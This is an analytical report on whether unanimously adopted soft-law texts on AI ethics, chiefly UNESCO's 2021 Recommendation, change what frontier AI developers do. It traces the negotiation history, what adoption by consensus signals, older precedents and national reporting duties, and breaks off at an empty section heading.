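# Do unanimous AI ethics principles change what AI developers do?

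## The texts, and how one could reach a developer

Since 2019 governments have agreed on several international texts about how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The main one for this report is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the AI Recommendation), which the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) adopted in November 2021. Lawyers call such texts soft law, which means that they state agreed international norms but create no legally binding duty. No court can fine a government, let alone a company, for ignoring one.

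Whether the texts matter anyway is an open question, especially for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The debate tends to conflate whether a government that adopts a text is committed to it with whether the text becomes useful to somebody who can put pressure on a company, such as a regulator, a judge, a large customer or an employee. A text adopted by insincere governments can still help a sincere campaigner.

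### The AI Recommendation

UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of all its member states, commissioned the text in November 2019. A group of 24 independent experts drafted it in 2020, and government-nominated specialists negotiated it online in April and June 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) counts 102 member states at those sessions. The United States, home of most frontier developers, attended only as an observer because it was not a member at the time. The General Conference adopted the result on 23 November 2021, and UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that all member states agreed to it.

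The rules in UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996) define a recommendation as a text in which the Conference formulates "principles and norms for the international regulation of any particular question" and invites states to take whatever legislative or other steps are needed to apply them at home. A recommendation ranks below a convention, which is a treaty that states ratify. A convention needs a two-thirds majority, while a recommendation needs only a simple majority. If a draft convention wins only a simple majority, the Conference may turn it into a draft recommendation. Unanimity therefore added no legal force to the AI Recommendation, which would have had the same standing if nearly half the states voting had opposed it.

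Member states do have some duties, but these concern how they handle the text, not its content. Under UNESCO's constitution, each state must submit a recommendation to its competent national authorities within a year of the session that adopted it, and must later report on what it has done. Those authorities can decide what to do next, since the operative clause of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends that states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis". *UNESCO instruments*, from the campaign group Right to Education, holds that states are "politically and morally obliged" to carry out UNESCO recommendations, which is probably the strongest claim anyone can make.

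The text sets out four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles follow, including proportionality, fairness, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability. The text then covers eleven areas of policy action, including ethical impact assessment, data policy, gender, culture, education, labour and health. Much of this is general, but some provisions are specific enough for a reader to check. Under these, nobody should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance, states should not give AI systems legal personality, and users should be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine that imitates one.

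The text has little detail on the matters that most occupy a frontier developer. Its principle on safety and security is two sentences long and contains no test or threshold. A later paragraph leaves it to states and international organisations to develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency". A company could not use the text to determine whether a new model was safe enough to release.

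Paragraph 4 addresses the text to member states, both as users of AI and as the authorities responsible for regulating it. It adds that the text "also provides ethical guidance to all AI actors", a term that covers everyone from researchers and companies to end-users. The main action under the policy areas is for governments to put measures in place and ensure that companies adhere to them. A few sentences name companies alongside states, saying for example that both should develop "due diligence and oversight mechanisms" and monitor AI systems through all phases of their life. But companies had no vote on the text, did not accept it, and do not have to report to UNESCO.

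### The OECD principles and the UN resolution

The OECD AI Principles are older than UNESCO's text. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy market democracies, adopted them in May 2019 as a non-binding recommendation on trustworthy AI and revised them in May 2024. They combine principles for the people and firms that build or run AI systems with advice to governments. They have an advantage over UNESCO's text in reaching a frontier developer because the United States belonged to the OECD when it adopted them. The G20, the group of major economies, issued its own principles for trustworthy AI in 2019.

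In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265. The United States led the draft, and more than 120 other states backed it (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). The resolution covers only non-military AI. Its main theme is development, meaning that AI should speed progress towards the UN's 2030 goals and that poorer countries should share in the benefits. It also encourages states to regulate AI, and to find and reduce risks before anyone deploys a system. A legal commentary, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), points out that the resolution sets goals and principles but creates no rules, starts no process towards a treaty and proposes no form of international governance. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a companion resolution, which China sponsored and the United States supported.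 It adopted both resolutions without a vote.

A text adopted "without a vote" may have been adopted by consensus or by acclamation. Consensus means that no participant formally objects. InforMEA, a UN-run reference site on environmental treaties, defines such an objection as a formal statement, spoken or written, that a delegation opposes adoption. A few objectors can prevent consensus. *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* recounts that Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the final text at the conference on the Arms Trade Treaty. Some delegations argued that an overwhelming majority still amounted to consensus, but the president ruled that it did not. Acclamation means general assent in the room, with no vote counted or recorded. Under either procedure, a state shows only that it did not think the text worth blocking. That is weaker than active support,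 and press reports tend to miss the difference. For example, AP's *The UN adopts a resolution* (2024) treated the absence of a vote in March 2024 as support from all 193 members.

### From adoption to a release decision

The full route from one of these texts to a change in a frontier model has six steps: adoption, follow-up by a government, national law or policy, pressure from outside the company, company policy, and a decision about engineering or release. Ethical impact assessment, the first of UNESCO's policy areas, is a good test case for this route. The assessment is a structured study of whom an AI system could help or harm, together with measures to prevent the harm.

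1. States adopt the wording. They did so in 2021, although Russia had reserved its position on this provision during the negotiations.
2. A government follows up. Some ministry has to take charge of the text, bring it before the people who can act on it, and persuade them that impact assessment deserves their time.
3. That government makes a law or policy that covers private developers. The wording offers an easy way out here. Paragraph 53 calls for a procedure "particularly for public authorities", so a state could assess its own welfare and policing software, report success to UNESCO, and never touch a company that trains large models.
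4. Somebody outside the company uses the rule. A regulator demands to see the assessment, or a government department refuses to buy the product without one, or a journalist discovers that it does not exist.
5. The company writes assessment into its own procedures and gives a named person the power to hold up a release. Developers that already have a safety framework (published rules for testing their models and for what to do when these reach dangerous capabilities) would have to fit the assessment into it, or give it equal weight.
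6. An assessment turns up a problem, and the company retrains the model, restricts a feature or delays the launch. If the launch date was fixed beforehand and nobody will move it, the company has gained a document and nothing else has changed.

A long chain can easily break even when each link is likely to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links after adoption has a 70 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others. The whole chain then has about a 17 per cent chance of holding (0.7⁵). Real links are not independent, since a government keen enough to pass a law is also more likely to enforce it, so the true odds could be much better than 17 per cent. They could also be worse if one link hardly ever holds.

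A developer's staff could also adopt UNESCO's text without any law requiring it, and an investor or a union could cite it to them. Under paragraph 120, companies based in a country with ethical standards for AI should keep to those standards when they export to countries without any. But where a developer is based can also break the chain near its beginning. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023, but in July 2025 it announced its third withdrawal, which takes effect on 31 December 2026 according to Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO*. So for most of the leading developers, the home government either had no part in adopting the AI Recommendation or is leaving the organisation that promotes it.

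### Compliance, effect and how to tell them apart

A developer that tests a new model for risks to human rights before putting it on the market complies with what UNESCO recommends in paragraph 51, even if nobody who works there has heard of UNESCO. Compliance is conduct that matches a text, whatever caused it, so it doesn't show that the text did anything. That depends on the text's effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the text.

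Compliance with a text is different from the text having an effect. If a text recommends what everyone already does, everyone will comply with it and it will change nothing. Negotiators who need everybody's assent have a reason to write such texts. A demanding text may move a company from no assessment to a poor one, which is an effect without compliance. Adoption doesn't guarantee compliance either. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) observed in the week of adoption that UNESCO's members included countries known to use AI for the mass surveillance that the text rejects. This is fair evidence about those governments' commitment, but not about whether a campaigner in one of those countries, or in a country that sells the equipment, could use the clause.

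Nobody can observe what developers would have done if UNESCO had adopted nothing, so the effect has to be inferred. Four tests help with this, and the later evidence has to be checked against all of them.

Timing comes first because it is the easiest test to apply. Conduct that predates a text cannot be its effect. However, governments had the draft AI Recommendation from September 2020, so a well-informed ministry could have acted on it early. The test is mainly useful for ruling out a text's influence and does little to establish it.

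The second test is whether legislators, judges, regulators or company staff cite the text when they explain what they did. A citation proves that somebody knew of the text, but it takes little effort, and a company can add UNESCO's name to a policy it decided on other grounds. A citation is stronger evidence when it has consequences, as when a court relies on a text to rule against a party that would rather have ignored it. The absence of citations is only weak evidence that a text had no influence, because an idea can pass from an international text into a national guideline and then into a company's rules without its source being named.

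The third is contrast, which means checking whether conduct differed in places or companies to which the text did not apply. It is by far the best where it is available, but unanimity makes it hard to use, because no unaffected group is left for comparison when every state adopts a text. The United States was outside UNESCO in 2021, but comparing its developers with the rest would be unreliable because they also differ in money, talent and domestic law, any of which could outweigh the influence of a recommendation. It is more promising to compare states by how they followed up, for example those that took up UNESCO's readiness assessment (a questionnaire-based review of a country's laws, institutions and capacity for AI governance) and those that did not.

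The last test is whether there is a better rival explanation, and for frontier developers there nearly always is. In July 2023 the heads of seven large American AI companies made voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust at the White House. That October a presidential order required developers of powerful systems to share safety test results with the US government, and G7 leaders welcomed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In November, 28 states and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which included safety testing among the policies to pursue. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, got its final approval in May 2024. If a company began publishing test results in late 2024, the timing would fit UNESCO's text, but it would also fit all of these rivals. Most of them are more recent or more specific than UNESCO's text, or are backed by a government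 with power over the company.

### Three older records

The AI texts are recent, and five years is a short time for a UNESCO instrument to enter national law, so a lack of visible effect by now is only moderate evidence that none will come. Older soft law has had decades to succeed or fail, and three cases are relevant to different steps by which a text could reach a developer.

The closest comparison is UNESCO's Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights (the bioethics declaration), adopted by acclamation in 2005. It came from the same organisation, concerns a technical field in which experts make the daily decisions, and shows what can happen at the stage of national law and professional practice. Its formal rank is slightly different, because UNESCO's constitution requires member states to bring recommendations and conventions before national authorities, but not declarations.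 A summary published by the Austrian Academy of Sciences describes UNESCO declarations as principles and norms "intended to inspire" states. The bigger difference is between the fields. Medicine had licensed doctors, hospital ethics committees and research review boards long before 2005, and they could put a declaration to use. AI engineers need no licence, and no outside committee has to approve a training run.

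The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is a non-binding agreement in which 35 European and North American states, from both sides of the Cold War, set out commitments on security, cooperation and human rights. Several of the governments that signed it had no evident intention of honouring the passages on rights, so it is a direct test of whether outsiders can use a text whose signatories are insincere. However, the Final Act was aimed at states, so dissidents could quote a government's own promises back to it, while a frontier developer can truthfully reply that it made no promises to UNESCO.

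That reply is harder to make under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, first issued in 1976, in which governments address recommendations directly to companies. Each participating government runs a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and hears complaints that a company has broken them. The AI Recommendation has no such office. The conduct in complaints under the Guidelines also tends to be easier to see than an AI company's. Workers know when a factory has dismissed union members, and villagers know when a river is polluted, but few people outside an AI company know how it tested a model or what it found.

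All three cases may reflect selection bias. People still discuss Helsinki because so much happened afterwards, while conference declarations that had no visible effect have not been studied. The older records are therefore better evidence of how soft law works when it succeeds than of how often it succeeds.

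## What adoption without a vote does to a text, and what it signals

Diplomats who want a text that nobody opposes have to deal with every objection a government is prepared to press. They can persuade the government to drop it, offer something in return, cut the disputed passage or make it vaguer, or record the objection in the meeting's report and hope the government then stays silent. UNESCO's negotiators did all of these in 2005 and again in 2021, with rather different results.

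### The bioethics declaration in 2005

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, a group of independent experts, met six times over 18 months to write a preliminary draft. Government experts then held two sessions, in April and June 2005, to revise it into a text their governments could accept. The US Mission to UNESCO's *Negotiations on Bioethics Declaration* (2005), a cable sent to Washington after the June session, is a detailed inside account. The diplomats who wrote it had a reason to play up their successes, and only part of it is public, so it is better evidence of what changed than of whether the US caused the changes.

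In April many delegations disliked the experts' draft but could not agree on what was wrong with it, or even on what subjects it should cover. The chairman, Pablo Sader of Uruguay, looked for compromises in informal talks. By the end of June, the ninety negotiating states had dealt with the main disputes in several ways.

The delegates made the text more general. The experts had written an article on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a serious possible harm before science has proved that it will happen. The American diplomats thought the article muddled and potentially troublesome. The delegates replaced it with a sentence in favour of promoting "appropriate assessment and adequate management of risk". That sentence could pass because no government is against appropriate assessment, but for the same reason it is of little use to a critic of a risky experiment.

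Delegates weakened the experts' draft by changing every "shall" to "should" or "is to be". "Shall" is the normal verb in treaties, and the US had objected that a declaration is not a treaty. The change had no immediate legal effect, since neither version would have bound anyone, but "shall" would have been more useful to a lawyer arguing years later that states had accepted an obligation. Delegates also removed the concept of "implementation", the provision for states to report to UNESCO, and a reference to future instruments. The US mission told Washington that it would keep watching for any attempt to turn the declaration into a convention.

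The delegates deleted the experts' definition of bioethics, which had included the social sciences and humanity's relationship to the biosphere, and didn't replace it. Some delegations wanted the declaration to cover the environment and social conditions, while the US wanted it to cover only medicine and the life sciences. The delegates limited the stated scope to medicine and the life sciences but kept some of the wider material in weaker wording. For example, they changed human beings' "special responsibility" to protect the environment to a "role" in protecting it.

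Delegates also traded concessions. Brazil proposed, with broad support, making the promotion of health a duty of governments. The US offered to call it a "central purpose" instead, and the meeting accepted. By the diplomats' account, the goodwill won them support on other points. In April several states fought hard against any mention of respect for human life. They accepted one in June, after the US secured a line in the preamble under which the declaration should be read consistently with domestic and international law. A government that disliked a passage could then assume that its own law would limit the passage's effect.

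The meeting approved the draft of UNESCO's bioethics declaration after midnight, as the translators were leaving. The chairman had declared the articles on informed consent approved after a brief discussion, and Canada entered formal reservations to them. The US had won most of what it wanted but had not yet decided whether it could join the consensus. Less than four months later, the General Conference adopted the declaration by acclamation, as UN News Centre's *UNESCO adopts Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights* (2005) reported. UNESCO said at the time that it was still up to states to create laws suited to their cultures and traditions.

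### The AI text before and after governments negotiated it

The AI Recommendation went through similar stages. The 24 experts wrote a first version in six weeks in the spring of 2020. UNESCO put it out for consultation, received more than 50,000 comments, and sent governments a revised version, the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), that September. Government experts approved a later version, UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the following June. Comparing these two drafts shows what changed during the government stage, but not which changes UNESCO's staff made in early 2021 in response to written comments and which changes delegates made in the meetings.

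| Subject | Experts' draft, September 2020 | Governments' text, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Force of the text | States should apply the provisions | States should apply them "on a voluntary basis" |
| Role of companies | States should ensure that companies and others assume their responsibilities | States should engage companies and others so that they play their respective roles |
| Decisions made by algorithm | People have a right to know about them | People should be fully informed, have access to the reasons where their rights are affected, and be able to ask a person to correct the decision |
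| Testing before release | No rule | Developers should test systems that may endanger human rights before putting them on the market |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | No rule | Nobody should use AI for either |
| Access to code and data | Transparency may require developers to share them where serious harm to human rights is foreseeable | Almost the same |
| Comparison between countries | UNESCO could publish an index | No index |

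The first two rows and the last show clear losses. The second is the most serious for anyone who hopes to influence a frontier developer, because a state can "engage" a company by inviting it to a conference. Governments also dropped a provision for an international legal framework on cooperation in AI. On market power, they replaced a call to intervene against AI monopolies with a call to prevent the abuse of dominant positions, which is closer to what competition law in many countries already does.

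The row on algorithmic decisions is harder to score. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), some states did not want to recognise any rights beyond those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, so the meeting removed the word "right". But the new wording is longer and more practical. Someone refused a loan by an algorithm would probably do better with a named employee who can reverse the decision than with a right to know that an algorithm was involved.

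The delegates diluted parts of the text, but they also strengthened it with additions. One of these, the rule on testing before release, comes closer than anything else in the document to a frontier developer's daily work. Another addition is the precautionary principle, which the delegates' predecessors had removed from the bioethics declaration. Under paragraph 86, precaution must prevail where nobody can show that an AI application will work as intended or that its safeguards justify it. However, the paragraph is in the chapter on the environment, so it would be hard to apply to a model that helps people write malicious code.

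Governments also kept the sentence on sharing code and data despite an objection from Singapore. Its delegation pointed out that the text did not specify who would receive the code, and that a general requirement might harm privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. The objection is reasonable, and a developer asked to share its code or data could raise it again, since the text does not resolve it.

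UNESCO's experts, not governments, weakened one passage that matters for frontier AI. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) called in May for continuous support for research on the safety of long-term AI "to avoid catastrophic harms". By September, before UNESCO sent the draft to governments for comment, the experts had reduced this to research on potential safety and security risks, with no mention of catastrophe. Over the same months they strengthened the text on transparency, from saying that it does not usually include sharing code to saying that in serious cases it might.

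Consensus also gave individual states less of a veto than the word suggests. Delegates considered more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs in a little over 40 hours of informal consultations, about eight minutes per amendment. A state that found no support usually gave way. When Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in the paragraph on open data, a large majority refused, arguing that the text was non-binding and that everyone understood national law would be respected. UNESCO's rapporteur recorded that the meeting rejected the proposal "by consensus" and, in the next sentence, that Russia wished to note its concern. Russia had concerns or reservations recorded on seven points.

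States in Russia's position probably gave way because adoption needed only a simple majority, so a lone objector could have forced a vote but would have lost it. The 2005 case suggests that a larger or better-placed objector wins more concessions. If the United States had been negotiating in 2021, as it was in 2005, the testing rule might not have stayed in the text.

### What acclamation tells an observer

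Acceptance of a text helps show which governments will act on it only if governments that mean to act are more likely to accept than those that don't. For this, acceptance generally has to impose a burden, and a heavier one on governments that don't mean to act. Ratifying a treaty can meet this condition, because a government has to get the treaty through its parliament and may then face lawsuits under it. Adoption without a vote only requires a government to stay silent when the chair asks for objections, which is almost no burden whether or not it intends to act.

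An invented example shows how much information is lost. Suppose 60 of 193 states intend to act on a text's content. If all 193 accept the text, the chance that a randomly chosen state will act is 60/193, or 31 per cent, the same as before any state accepted it. Now suppose joining is costly, for instance because each member must pay for outside inspection of its AI laws. Fifty of the 60 willing states join, as do 13 of the other 133, for reasons of their own. The chance that a state which joined will act is now 50/63, or 79 per cent. Staying out is also informative, since only 10 of the 130 states that did so will act, or about 8 per cent.

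An observer can identify willing states more reliably when they join a text much more often than other states do. In the example, 83 per cent of willing states join the demanding text, against 10 per cent of the others, but all states are equally likely to accept the undemanding one. The 60 willing states intended to act from the start, and neither text changes what any state does, so the example shows only how well an observer can identify those states.

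The 2021 record closely fits the first half of the example. At the end of the negotiations, Russia had the rapporteur note that it might have difficulty implementing parts of the text, but it let the adoption go through. Nobody asked the rapporteur to record a reservation about the clause on social scoring and mass surveillance, although IPS noted at the time that UNESCO's members included governments known for such surveillance. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* (2021) described the adoption as unanimous and named China and the UK among the adopters. If a government with a large surveillance programme doesn't register any doubt about a clause against surveillance, it most likely expects no consequences. The reservations in the rapporteur's report tell an observer more about governments' commitment than the adoption does.

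High compliance later on would not settle whether a text had changed behavior. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, responded to scholars who had noticed that states mostly comply with their treaties although hardly anyone enforces them. Those scholars held that states break rules less often by calculation than because the rules are unclear or because they lack the means to follow them, so help and discussion work better than punishment. Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but rejected the conclusion. They argued that states choose which treaties to write and join, and often write ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance is then a sign that the agreement is shallow. The deeper an agreement, meaning the further it moves states from what they would otherwise have done,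 the more they gain by cheating and the more enforcement it needs.

They were writing about treaties, but the problem is at least as bad for soft law. The EU's data protection regulation has required impact assessments for high-risk uses of personal data since 2018. When EU governments accepted the AI Recommendation's call for privacy impact assessments in 2021, they were already complying with most of it. An official could truthfully report this to UNESCO as a success. A researcher looking for evidence of an effect would have to examine the provisions that went beyond a country's existing practice, where compliance is likely to be worst.

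### The case for texts that everybody accepts

Defenders of UNESCO's declarations have mostly answered by appealing to moral authority. They include Noëlle Lenoir, the first chair of the International Bioethics Committee, and Henk ten Have, who ran UNESCO's ethics division when it produced the bioethics declaration. They argue that such a text carries weight because no state opposed it. A convention binds only the states that ratify it, and any other state can dismiss it as somebody else's standard, but no member can say this about a declaration adopted by acclamation. *Towards a global biopolicy*, a collection of talks on the bioethics declaration, states in its introduction that member states "committed themselves and the international community" to the principles of bioethics, for the first time in a single text.

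"Committed" overstates what governments intended, because Canada had entered reservations and the Americans had doubts. It is more plausible as a description of what governments can decently say afterwards. A minister can ignore an accepted text but will find it awkward to call it foreign or to say that nobody knows what ethical standard applies. It also helps that the drafters borrowed from stronger law. Andorno, a bioethicist at the University of Zurich, observes that such instruments appeal to human rights to reinforce their provisions. Human rights treaties bind the states that have ratified them, so those states are already obliged to follow part of the content, even though the text itself is not binding.

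The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal made a different defence in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They treat legalisation as a matter of degree, measured by how binding a text is, how precise it is, and how far states delegate its interpretation and enforcement. An arrangement is soft if it is weak on one or more of these. States have good reasons to choose soft arrangements. They can reach agreement more quickly and easily, give up less sovereignty, compromise despite different interests and degrees of readiness, and learn about a problem before committing themselves to a solution. Hard law makes promises more credible, so the right choice depends on what states need.

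On this account, the signalling argument is correct, but soft law is failing at a task that states did not give it. The point about learning is especially strong for AI. UNESCO's members adopted their text in 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a treaty with precise technical rules from that time would have become outdated. But a soft text helps states learn only if somebody compares their experiences and revisits the wording. Apart from a few precise provisions, the AI Recommendation is soft on all three of Abbott and Snidal's dimensions.

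A third defence is that negotiators can set more ambitious targets when the result will bind them less. In 1987 the countries around the North Sea agreed, in a ministerial declaration without legal force, to cut their discharges of nutrients and toxic substances into the sea by about half within a decade. They would have hesitated to write that target into a treaty. Most of them met it for phosphorus, but the cuts in nitrogen generally fell short. Even so, a large cut that misses an ambitious target can be worth more than full compliance with a modest one. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) builds on this distinction between compliance and effect.

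The AI negotiations provide direct evidence of such a bargain. Russia asked for the words "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought them superfluous in a non-binding text, but the meeting agreed to add them. The next paragraph covered the role of businesses and other parties. UNESCO's rapporteur wrote that delegates agreed not to weaken its language too much, partly because the text was non-binding and partly because they had just added "voluntary". The concession on force therefore helped preserve some content, but not much, since in this same paragraph "ensure assumption of responsibilities" had become "engage". Negotiators also don't reliably make this trade, since delegates weakened the bioethics declaration even though it was just as non-binding.

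The North Sea countries were also a small group with a shared problem and a numerical target. 193 governments probably could not have agreed on anything so exact. States have one less reason to resist strong wording when a text is non-binding, but the need for universal agreement gives them another reason to resist it.

All of these defences concern governments and their intentions, but acclamation also has a clear advantage in making the text useful to other people. In the invented example, 133 governments do not intend to act. If everyone accepts the text, campaigners in all 133 countries can quote something that their own government let through. With the text that is harder to accept, they can do so in only 13. Acceptance by acclamation is useless as a signal because it does not separate the governments that intend to act from the rest, but for the same reason it gives the text to the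 people who most need it. Dissidents used the Helsinki Final Act, another consensus text, in this way.

Such people need wording that they can compare with somebody's conduct. The clause on mass surveillance is good for this, because a journalist can check a procurement contract against it. The 2005 sentence on the adequate management of risk is nearly useless. The testing rule falls in between. It applies to systems "identified as potential risks to human rights", but the drafters did not say who identifies them. Read literally, the rule requires no testing from a developer that never identifies its model as a risk. A regulator could close that gap with one line in a national rule, but an activist who has only UNESCO's text cannot.

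### Who was in the room

Campaigners can make the most use of a text when they can show that the government they are addressing agreed to it. UNESCO presented the AI Recommendation as universal, saying in a statement quoted by UN News that there had been "no universal standards" on these questions until then. Participation in the drafting was much narrower. Seventy countries took part in the informal consultations that settled most of the wording, and 48 member states had sent written comments on the September draft. At the formal meetings of government experts, 102 member states were present, 53 per cent of the membership, and the other 91 sent nobody. Many of those 91 are small and have few diplomats to spare, so their absence is poor evidence of indifference. But their acceptance of the text in November did not come from having argued over it.

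The number 193 is also misleading because it happens to equal the membership of the United Nations, so a headline about 193 countries can seem to be about the whole world. UNESCO's list differed from the UN's in that it included Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue but lacked the United States, Israel and Liechtenstein.

The American absence is part of a long pattern. The United States helped to found UNESCO and left at the end of 1984, complaining of politicisation and bad management. It returned in October 2003, in time to negotiate the bioethics declaration. In 2011 it stopped paying its dues after UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member, and two years later it lost its vote. It left again at the end of 2018, together with Israel, so it was not a member at any point from the commissioning of the AI text to its adoption. It came back in July 2023, partly because the Biden administration worried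 that China was filling the gap in setting standards for AI. Its third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026.

UNESCO adopted the AI Recommendation without a vote, but its members held a recorded vote on the United States' return in 2023, so anyone could see where each government stood. Members approved the return by 132 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions, and China and Russia were among those against.

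Rejoining UNESCO made the United States one of the member states the AI Recommendation addresses, but it did not make the country a participant in the earlier adoption. The one-year deadline for governments to submit the text to their national authorities had also passed by then. An American official could reasonably have said in 2024 that the United States agreed with much of the text but had never accepted it.

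This affects developers unequally. The UK, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, took part in the negotiations and asked for changes to the paragraph on privacy. China, where the strongest openly available models are developed, also accepted the text. A campaigner in London can therefore quote the rule on testing before release to a government that helped to write the document. A campaigner in Beijing could in principle quote it to a government that accepted it, but would take some personal risk. Campaigners in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, can't say that their government accepted the rule, because the US had left the organisation that produced it before drafting began.

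## When governments are asked to report

A government that let a text through without meaning to act on it may still find it awkward to be asked, a few years later, what it has done. International bodies usually ask through periodic reports, which are inexpensive and which governments accept more readily than inspections. *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons 2020), a study of reporting under human rights treaties, notes that 85 of 227 arms control agreements have no stronger form of monitoring than self-reporting.

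UNESCO's constitution already obliges states to report on recommendations. When the General Conference adopted the AI Recommendation, Audrey Azoulay, then Director-General, promised to ask governments to report regularly on their "progress and practices", according to the announcement *UNESCO Member States Adopt First Global Agreement on AI Ethics* (2021).

### What a national report can contain

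UNESCO's staff send governments a questionnaire, and governments answer by describing their own measures. The staff then summarise the answers, and the governing body takes note of the summary. Suppose UNESCO wanted to know what had become of the rule that developers should test risky AI systems before putting them on the market.

A questionnaire could ask whether a country has a law requiring such tests, or which companies have run them and what they found. It is much more likely to ask about the law. UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation* described recommendations as intended to influence national laws and practices. Governments answering a questionnaire written with that aim will list statutes, strategies and committees.

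The ministry official who fills in the form can look up a statute and name the agency that enforces it, but will know how a company tested a particular model only if the company had to tell the government. Even then, the regulator may keep the results confidential. The official also has a reason to mention a voluntary code of practice without adding that hardly any company follows it.

UNESCO's staff combine the governments' answers into a consolidated report. They might write that 60 per cent of the governments that replied have "adopted measures" on testing, counting a binding law and a page of advice the same. The staff have little to check the answers against, and they work for the governments that supplied them. Readers can learn from the percentage how common such measures are among the countries that replied, but not whether those that replied include the few countries with frontier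 developers.

Taking note of a report means acknowledging it without approving or criticising it. Nobody learns anything new about a company at this point, but the meeting gives journalists a date on which to ask their own government what it wrote.

Government reports can show that a government followed up and made a law, but they can show what happened inside a company only where the law requires the company to disclose it. A country with such a law could report, for instance, how many test results its regulator had received and how many releases the regulator had delayed.

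### The survey of 2002 and the refusal of 2005

UNESCO had tried a survey of this kind on its Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights, which the General Conference adopted unanimously and by acclamation in November 1997. Two years later the Conference endorsed guidelines for putting the declaration into practice. UNESCO presented them as a way to strengthen its members' "moral commitment."

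In 2002, UNESCO sent out about 2,500 questionnaires under those guidelines and got back about 100, very few of them from states. Its official report nonetheless described the information as rich. A year later, in the preamble to a declaration on human genetic data, UNESCO welcomed the international community's "firm support" for the genome declaration and its impact in member states that had drawn on it.

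Some states may well have drawn on the declaration, but a 4 per cent response rate is too low to show how many. Suppose 80 of the 100 replies had described some use of it. The true share would be 3 per cent if none of the other 2,400 recipients had used it, and 99 per cent if all of them had. People who reply are also more likely to have something to report.

The missing replies are only weak evidence that the declaration had no effect, because a parliament can copy a principle into law even if a ministry never answers the questionnaire. They are better evidence that governments faced few consequences for ignoring UNESCO.

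In 2005 governments removed the reporting provision from the draft bioethics declaration. The United States, Canada, Germany and India were the most vocal opponents. They may have expected reports to lead to uncomfortable questions. The Soviet Union and its allies had resisted reporting for a similar reason in 1950, when they called it interference in domestic affairs during the drafting of the treaty on civil and political rights. The Americans were also wary of a convention, and because treaties typically require reporting, they may have objected more to the implication that the declaration resembled a treaty than to the reports themselves. Administrative burden is unlikely to have been the main reason, at least for the United States, Canada and Germany, which could easily have spared the staff.

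The duty to report came with the AI Recommendation's formal status, whatever the delegates thought of it in 2021, so its advocates did not have to win the argument for reporting again.

### The first round on AI, and a better documented one

It is hard to establish what governments have done about that duty. A search turns up no count of national reports on the AI Recommendation, and neither the list of questions nor a consolidated report is easy to find. Governments may still have sent reports that UNESCO dealt with in papers for its governing bodies, which few outsiders read. Without this information, an outsider cannot tell whether UNESCO asked about frontier developers, or compare countries that reported with countries that did not, which would be one of the few available ways to look for an effect.

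UNESCO's governing bodies may not have a clear view either. *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026), an inspection of UNESCO for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, found that the organisation had no central system for tracking decisions, which limited what its governing bodies could monitor. It also found that the office serving those bodies was critically short of staff. These findings are about UNESCO's management in general, not the AI Recommendation, but they make it less likely that anyone follows up when a ministry's report is late or empty.

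The nearest substitute for the missing figures is the reporting on UNESCO's Recommendation on Open Science, which encourages researchers to share their publications, data and methods. The General Conference adopted it in November 2021, at the same session as the recommendation on AI ethics. If UNESCO kept both texts on the same timetable, the first reports on each were due at about the same time. UNESCO's *A step towards global open science monitoring* (2025) records that 77 countries, about 40 per cent of the membership, had reported on open science by June 2025. According to Japan's National Diet Library, in *UNESCO Releases First Consolidated Report* (2025), UNESCO then published a consolidated report, which was to go to the Executive Board and the General Conference that autumn, and planned a fuller analysis for early 2026.

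Seventy-seven governments reported, a large improvement on 2002. Some described better coordination and new national platforms, while others admitted to low awareness, fragmented systems and trouble reforming how they assess research. Governments would probably have left out these problems if they had expected only an exchange of praise.

The 60 per cent of member states that did not report still matter. If 60 of the 77 that did had reported a new policy, the share of all member states with one could lie anywhere between 31 and 91 per cent. Open science is also an easier subject to report on than frontier AI. Much of the work takes place in universities and libraries that governments fund, and a ministry can count how many of a university's papers are free to read. It cannot count the safety tests that a private company runs on an unreleased model. AI gets more political attention, so more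 governments might reply, but their replies would probably contain less about what developers do.

### Evidence that reporting can change conduct

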